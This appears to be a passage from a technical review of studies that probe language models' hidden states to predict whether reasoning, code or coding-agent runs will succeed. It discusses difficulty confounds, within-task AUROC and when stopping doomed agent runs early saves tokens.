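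Such a signal should fail where haste doesn't predict mistakes. On GSM8K, where the probe had done little better than chance, when a solution stated its answer barely distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.53, versus 0.78 on the logic problems). With a sister version of the model, the probe scored 57% on the logic problems, with an interval that includes chance. The evidence for an early within-question signal therefore comes from one task and one version of one model.

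#### Is it hidden from the text?

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, argue that models detect their errors from the first step without showing it. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the hidden state at the first step of maths solutions had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.59 for a classifier based on the words of that step. But the hidden state also contains information about the problem, which the word classifier was not given, so the gap could be another effect of difficulty.

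One test compared solutions to the same problem, though its probe seems to have read complete solutions, not first steps. In four models, wrong solutions got higher error scores on average, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, this corresponds to within-question AUROCs of only about 0.54 to 0.69. Each figure comes from 13 to 24 problems. In a distilled reasoning model, correct solutions got the higher error scores on average, but this difference comes from 14 problems and could easily be chance.

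A signal this weak has limited use for choosing among attempts. With 12 solutions per problem, choosing with the probe gave the right answer 62% of the time for the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 56% for choosing at random and 75% for taking the most common answer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, choosing with the probe did slightly worse than choosing at random.

### Checking an intermediate answer

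Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "Wait" and start again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the reasoning of six open models at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", then merged the pieces so that each passage contained one intermediate answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash found the answers and labelled them right or wrong. The researchers then applied a small probe to the model's hidden state at the last token of each passage.

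Most AUROCs were above 0.7. The highest, above 0.9, came from a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, a hard maths competition, but it was measured on only 104 answers to 25 problems.

The transfer results matter more here, because one of the four datasets, KnowLogic, consists of multiple-choice logic questions while the others are maths problems with open answers. These are the AUROCs for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Llama:

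| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic (multiple choice) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

A probe trained on reasoning about multiple-choice questions still ranked open maths answers fairly well. Its ranking score was 0.05 lower on GSM8K and 0.10 lower on MATH than the scores of probes trained on those datasets, and on AIME it matched the AIME-trained probe at 0.80. Its calibration worsened more, with the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy rising from 0.05 to 0.17 on GSM8K, from 0.03 to 0.19 on MATH and from 0.10 to 0.31 on AIME.

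This is some of the better evidence that a correctness signal can transfer from a fixed format to a free one, and it fits the earlier finding that a new format often requires a new cut-off. But even in the multiple-choice task, the probe read the end of a passage of free reasoning, not an option letter, so it read from much the same position in both formats. Zhang and colleagues also pooled answers from many problems and didn't compare the probe with a classifier that reads the same passage. Such a classifier might do well, since the passage contains the answer.

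The probe is useful regardless of where its information comes from. When the researchers stopped the model at the first intermediate answer that the probe scored above 0.85, the model wrote about 24% fewer tokens on MATH, and its accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave accuracy up to five points lower than using the probe at a similar length.

### Finding the step that went wrong

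A probe that recognises a bad solution may be unable to locate the mistake. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* tested this with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard maths problems. It defined the failing step by what the model could still achieve afterwards. Let Vₜ be the chance that the model reaches a right answer if it continues afresh from step t. The best chance from that point in the recorded solution is

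V*ₜ = max(Vₜ, Vₜ₊₁, …, V_T)

where T is the last step, and the failing step is the first at which V*ₜ is 0.1 or less. Suppose the model starts with a good chance of success, and the values after five steps are 0.75, 0, 0.5, 0 and 0. The failing step is the fourth, because the solution recovered from the low point after the second.

The researchers estimated these values using 4 to 16 new continuations at each point they checked. They compared several probes with a rule that uses only the solution's length and always places the failing step at the same relative depth. This rule is hard to beat because failing steps usually come late, at a median of 70% to 75% of the way through.

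For the smaller model, two probes trained on final answers or on the success of continuations scored below the rule in every run. A third probe, trained directly on the failing steps and given the whole finished solution, still didn't beat the rule in any of 10 runs on 2,289 solutions. An average of five versions of this probe beat the rule, but only under one of two training settings. For the larger model, the one probe tested also scored below the rule.

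The hidden states may still contain the location. A few continuations give only a rough estimate of each value, so many labels are probably off by a step or more. Some of the stored hidden states also came from before the end of the step they were meant to represent. The success of the averaged probe suggests that the hidden states contain some information, though not enough for a useful tool.

Detecting wrong solutions worked better. A probe for this had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier that used eleven features of the text. But with a cut-off of 0.5 on the larger model, the probe missed 81% of the wrong solutions that a single step had ruined, compared with 47% of those from which the model could still have recovered.

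### Code before the model writes it

Software tests give code a clearer correctness label than most free text has. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* tested Qwen3-4B on 444 programming tasks, using a probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. Removing the linear effect of prompt length from each dimension of the hidden state lowered the probe's AUROC only to 0.842.

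The study didn't control for difficulty in any other way, although the tasks came in easy, medium and hard tiers. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 100 tasks in each tier and the model passes 80 of the easy ones, 35 of the medium and 5 of the hard, for an overall pass rate of 40%, the same as in the study. A predictor that knows only the tier then has an AUROC of

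(80 × 160 + 35 × 95 + ½ × (80 × 20 + 35 × 65 + 5 × 95)) / (120 × 180) ≈ 0.85

The real pass rates by tier may differ, but a baseline that included tier would have been a much stronger test than one based on prompt length. The model could also write at most 1,024 tokens per attempt, so the probe may partly predict which tasks need long programs.

A probe at the end of the prompt can't tell a good attempt from a bad one, so it doesn't test the code itself, even with a perfect control for difficulty. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) uses a more suitable design that contrasts hidden states for right and wrong programs written for the same task. It is less obvious where a probe should read in a finished program than in a short answer, because a bug can be on any line. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) therefore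 compares probes that read one fixed token, several tokens or every token of the code.

### Where the signal is strongest

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tracked the signal through whole solutions in a model with 3 million parameters. They trained it on a puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target and can go back after a dead end. The AUROC for final correctness started above chance, dipped, and then rose to about 0.94 by the end. They found the same dip and rise in two ordinary language models on GSM8K. They suggest that information about the question fades as the model moves away from the prompt, while information about the answer builds up later.

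The signal is therefore strongest just before the final answer, and reading it there also gives the best results within a question. The end of a passage containing an intermediate answer is another good place to read it, but nobody has yet tested this within questions. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy in predicting correctness on MATH peaked at 79% at the end of such a passage and was about 10 points lower halfway through. The peak is modest because about 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "correct" would score about 77%.

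A warning this late can still help a little. Sun and colleagues made the model add another step before answering whenever their predictor flagged a solution. This corrected 26 of the 90 wrong solutions it had flagged but made 14 correct ones wrong, for a net accuracy gain of 0.9 percentage points. Adding a step to every solution lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

Changing the hidden states seems to work better early in the solution, if it works at all. Neither Nwadike and colleagues nor the looped-model study found a direction that reliably improved the reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues gained at most four points. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 79.3% to 83.3% when He and colleagues changed the hidden states in the first of five phases. Changing them in the last phase, where probes were most accurate but most of the solution was already written, had no effect.

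## Does the signal hold when the model acts as an agent?

Hidden states can help predict whether an agent needs a tool or has just made a faulty tool call. But early in a run, they barely help predict which attempt at a task will succeed. Probes that seem to predict failure early may mostly be detecting how hard the task is.

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the current state of a website or a folder of code, decides what to do, takes an action such as a search or an edit, and reads the result before acting again. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) points out that predicting an agent's failure means judging a run still in progress rather than a single step.

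In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) collected 22,714 runs of agents working on real software projects. The median run took 52 steps and about 36,000 tokens but changed the code only twice. A run counts as correct if the finished code passes its tests, so a probe that reads the model at step 5 has to predict the result of dozens of steps the model hasn't taken yet. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the consequences of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later.

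### Ten attempts at each task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used part of this collection, in which Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had each made ten attempts at 500 software tasks. The records include the exact tokens the models processed, so the researchers could run the same sequences through the models again to recover the hidden states.

They cut each run after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns and took the last written token's hidden state at four layers. They then trained linear probes to predict whether the run would fail, keeping all attempts at a task on the same side of the split.

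Their main measure, within-task AUROC, is the within-question AUROC for runs by the same model. If task u has Sᵤ successes, Fᵤ failures and an AUROC of Aᵤ, the overall score is

within-task AUROC = Σ SᵤFᵤAᵤ / Σ SᵤFᵤ

A task with five successes and five failures contributes 25 pairs, while one with nine successes and one failure contributes nine. Tasks that always succeed or always fail contribute none. That left 174 tasks for Qwen and 142 for Laguna, for which the researchers also had to leave out runs longer than 16,000 tokens to save memory.

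The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. After correction for the number of tests, one Qwen setting still differed from chance, with an AUROC of 0.551, but no Laguna setting did.

A broken probe doesn't explain these results. Adding a feature that gave away the outcome produced an AUROC of 1.000, while random noise or shuffled labels kept it near 0.5. Probes on the same hidden states could also identify the software project almost perfectly and explain up to 98% of the variation in length.

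These controls don't show how weak a signal the study could have missed. For Laguna, the standard error was 0.0193. An effect has to be about 2.80 standard errors from chance for a standard two-sided test to detect it 80% of the time, which puts the limit at

0.5 + 2.80 × 0.0193 ≈ 0.554

The study is therefore good evidence against an early linear signal of 0.554 or more in Laguna, but a signal of 0.53 could well exist. The study could even have missed a signal as large as Qwen's 0.551.

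Simple baselines beat the probes on pooled tasks. For Laguna, a classifier using only token position, its logarithm and the number of turns beat the best probe by 0.029 to 0.093 in pooled AUROC. The same classifier's within-task AUROC was only 0.502 to 0.503, close to chance. After one turn, token position probably reflects the length of the task description more than anything the agent has done.

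The same gap appears in predictors that read only visible behaviour, such as errors, repeated actions and message length. These results come from another collection of about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama 3 models:

| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in the first 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Behaviour in the first 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Behaviour in the first 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
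| Behaviour in the first 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate on the task, without reading the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |

### Later in the run and in weaker agents

The within-task signal in the table grows as the run goes on. Among the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the growth isn't just due to short runs dropping out.

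The signal was also stronger in weaker agents. After ten turns, it was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter version. In a third collection, which covered 17 models, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose (correlation −0.66). The weakest model scored 0.832, and the two strongest scored 0.444 and 0.490. One plausible reason is that weak agents fail in obvious ways, such as by repeating an action that already failed, while a strong agent's failed run looks much like a successful one.

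These later signals come from visible behaviour, not hidden states. The hidden-state probes stopped at turn 10, about a fifth of the way through a median Laguna run on these tasks and a quarter of the way through a median Qwen run. Behavioural features for the same two models were also near chance at that stage but reached 0.656 on complete runs. Hidden states may therefore contain a useful signal after turn 10 that this experiment could not detect.

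Tests of early prediction can overstate accuracy when they define "early" as a percentage of the run, because the run's final length is not known while the agent is still working. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published monitor that used such percentages. Its AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark, compared with 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that covered a similar amount of the run. Final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614, so much of the apparent gain came from information about length.

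### Stopping runs that seem doomed

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report much stronger early signals in *Doomed from the Start*. They tested three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters in TextCraft, a game about crafting items from recipes, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe read the last token of the agent's action, and the system stopped the run if the predicted risk of failure was too high.

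They chose the six cut-offs together because mistaken stops add up. If two checks each let through 98% of the runs that would succeed, together they let through 98% when they stop the same runs, but only 96% when they stop different ones. With a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, the system saved 24.7% to 60.2% of generated tokens, depending on the model and environment. With a target of 95%, it saved 13.6% to 45.0%.

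In TextCraft, the probe's AUROC after one round was 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. Probing hidden states also worked better than a classifier that used output probabilities, length and error messages. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, probing saved 41.6% of tokens at the 95% target, while the classifier saved 9.9%.

Ruan and colleagues also split the data by task, but their AUROCs pool different tasks, and their behavioural baseline doesn't include the wording of the task. A probe that detects difficult recipes could therefore score well after one round. The data include eight attempts at each TextCraft task and four at each WebShop task, so it should be possible to compare attempts at the same task, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

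One result suggests that the probes detect more than the difficulty of the request. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, the probes' AUROC rose from 0.591 after the first round to 0.896 after the third, even though the agent had the request from the start. Part of this rise could reflect difficulty, since search results may reveal that a product is hard to find on any attempt. The models are also small, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the clearest run-level signals in weaker agents, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

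The probes save tokens whichever signal they use. But if that signal is mostly task difficulty, the runs that the system stops by mistake, which would have succeeded, will mostly be on hard tasks. Restarting those tasks would not help much, because the next attempt would get a similar probe score. Ruan and colleagues measured the tokens saved but did not test how much using them for retries would help.

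### When does stopping early pay?

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs. A policy picked a task, drew one of that task's recorded runs at random and subtracted the tokens that run had used from a fixed budget. The aim was to solve as many different tasks as possible within the budget.

The choice of tasks greatly affected how many Qwen solved with 2 million tokens. It solved 53.0 on average when the policy took the tasks in turn, 162.0 when the policy favoured tasks with a high estimated chance of success relative to their token use, and 172.9 when the policy used the true success rates instead of estimates. Even a fixed ranking based on Laguna's success rates reached 166.6, because much the same tasks were hard for both models. These figures are somewhat inflated, since the policies were given each task's average token use from the recorded runs.

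Stopping runs early worked much less well than choosing tasks by difficulty. On 250 tasks for Laguna, a policy that only stopped runs, using a behavioural monitor after five turns, solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than the difficulty-based policy and did no better than taking the tasks in turn. Adding the monitor to the difficulty-based policy reduced the number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, but none of these changes was distinguishable from zero.

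The researchers then simulated monitors of different quality. With a budget of 10 million tokens, a monitor began to help when its within-task AUROC reached about 0.84. With 5 million tokens, the threshold was about 0.93. A monitor that made most of its mistakes on hard tasks needed an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00. Real monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55 early in the run. In another collection of coding runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

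A simple calculation shows why a weak monitor adds so little. Suppose a new attempt at a task succeeds with probability p₀, and the current run has used a share f of the usual cost. If the monitor puts the current run's chance of success at p, restarting gives better value only when

p < p₀(1 − f)

For a task that the agent solves 80% of the time, with 10% of the cost spent, p has to fall below 0.72 before the monitor stops the run. If its scores follow bell curves, a monitor with a within-task AUROC of 0.55 would stop fewer than 1% of runs. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.85 would stop about two thirds of the failing runs and 15% of the successful ones.

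The required accuracy depends on what the monitor is for. Asking a person to review a suspicious run does less harm than ending it, so a less accurate monitor might still be useful for requesting reviews. Stopping runs later also helps. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues point to FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that raises no alarms in the first 20 steps and trains partly on successful and failed runs of the same task. It cut token use by 14.6% to 20.4% while wrongly flagging 5% of runs.

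### Decisions with a nearby outcome

Probes do better when they predict something about the agent's current decision. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states show that it needs a tool. They had each model answer without tools and labelled a task as needing one if the answer was wrong. A linear probe then predicted this label from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Across six models, the probe's AUROC on new tasks ranged from 0.89 to 0.96.

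The researchers used the probe to choose a short opening sentence for the model's reply, saying either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. On average, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points. For Qwen3-4B, it also worked better than asking the model whether it could solve the task without a tool. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe and 87.1% when the model was asked.

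A probe that detects difficulty is useful for this purpose, because a model needs a calculator when a sum is too hard for it. The probe's prediction resembles P(IK), the chance that a model will answer a question correctly. The probe might still rely on obvious features of the prompt, such as very long numbers. Sun and colleagues' probe did better at some settings than one trained only to separate easy tasks from hard ones, but they concede that surface cues could still contribute. Without retraining, their probe had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80 on six sets of search questions, so part of the signal transfers.

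*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter label, under which a model needs a tool if it gets any of ten unaided attempts wrong. Probes predicted this label well for arithmetic in most models but less well for TruthfulQA. The models' actions disagreed with the label in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic cases. Qwen3-8B called the calculator unnecessarily in 38.2% of cases, while Llama 3.2 3B failed to call it when needed in 39.0%. The strict label exaggerates the problem, since a model that is right nine times out of ten can often skip the tool safely.

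A probe can also check a tool call after the model has written it. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) applied probes at the last token of finished calls by 18 models. After they excluded the least accurate models, most AUROCs were above 0.80. For many models, a probe trained on some types of error scored above 0.75 on others. This is encouraging because ordinary software checks may miss a wrong value in a correctly formatted call. But the tests used single, well-defined requests, and the scores combine easy and hard ones.

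Coding agents allow a more direct comparison between current and eventual correctness. Silva and colleagues trained probes to predict whether an agent's current code would pass its tests. The best AUROC was 0.83 for Qwen and 0.73 for Laguna. When they applied the probes to a second benchmark without retraining, AUROC fell by only 0.04 to 0.09 at the best layers.

They also trained probes to predict whether the code would pass some number of steps later. For Laguna on the 500-task benchmark, AUROC fell from about 0.77 for the current code to 0.55 for the code 25 steps later. On the second benchmark, it fell from about 0.82 to 0.65.

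Even the score for current code may overstate how well the probe distinguishes working repairs from failed ones. The original code fails the tests by design, so a probe can do fairly well by detecting whether the agent has edited it yet. The scores also pool tasks of different difficulty, so a probe could gain by detecting how hard the task is. Silva and colleagues found that probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.5, but this rules out neither explanation.

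### From one decision to a whole run

Even a perfect probe for the current step can be almost useless for predicting the whole run. Suppose a task takes n steps, each step is right with probability q, and a single mistake ruins the run. The chance of success is then s = qⁿ. A perfect probe for one step gives 1 if that step is right and 0 if it's wrong. As a predictor of the run's success, its AUROC is

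AUROC = 1 − ½ × (q − s)/(1 − s)

If a run succeeds only when all 50 of its steps are right, and half of runs succeed, then each step has about a 0.986 chance of being right, assuming the steps are independent and equally reliable. A monitor that judged one step perfectly would predict the run's outcome with an AUROC of only 0.514, because most failed runs go wrong at some other step. Judging all of the first ten steps perfectly would raise the AUROC only to 0.63. Agents can also repair their mistakes, which further weakens the link between one step and the outcome.

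An early probe could do better if most mistakes happened near the start. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by groups of agents and found that faults tended to enter early, and that the record usually contained enough evidence to stop the run. But it didn't examine successful runs. If those contain similar faults that the agents later fix, an early fault is a weaker sign that the run will fail.

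Finding the faulty step after a run is easier, because the whole record is available. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave small models transcripts of failed runs and trained probes to pick the step that caused the failure. On transcripts that averaged nine steps, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B was right 47.6% of the time, compared with at most 14.3% for the model itself when asked directly. On transcripts that averaged 29 steps, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%. Much stronger models that only read the text did about as well or better, scoring up to 52.4% on the shorter transcripts and 39.3% on the longer ones.

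A probe trained on multiple-choice questions is more like one that checks a finished tool call than one that predicts the outcome of a whole run, because in both multiple choice and a single tool call, the model makes one decision and the label applies to that decision. Good multiple-choice results are therefore a reason to test similar probes on tool calls, though none of these agent studies applied a multiple-choice probe without retraining it. Good multiple-choice results provide very little evidence about whether a probe can predict the success of a 50-step run, because even if the probe transferred perfectly to each decision, most of the outcome would remain undetermined.
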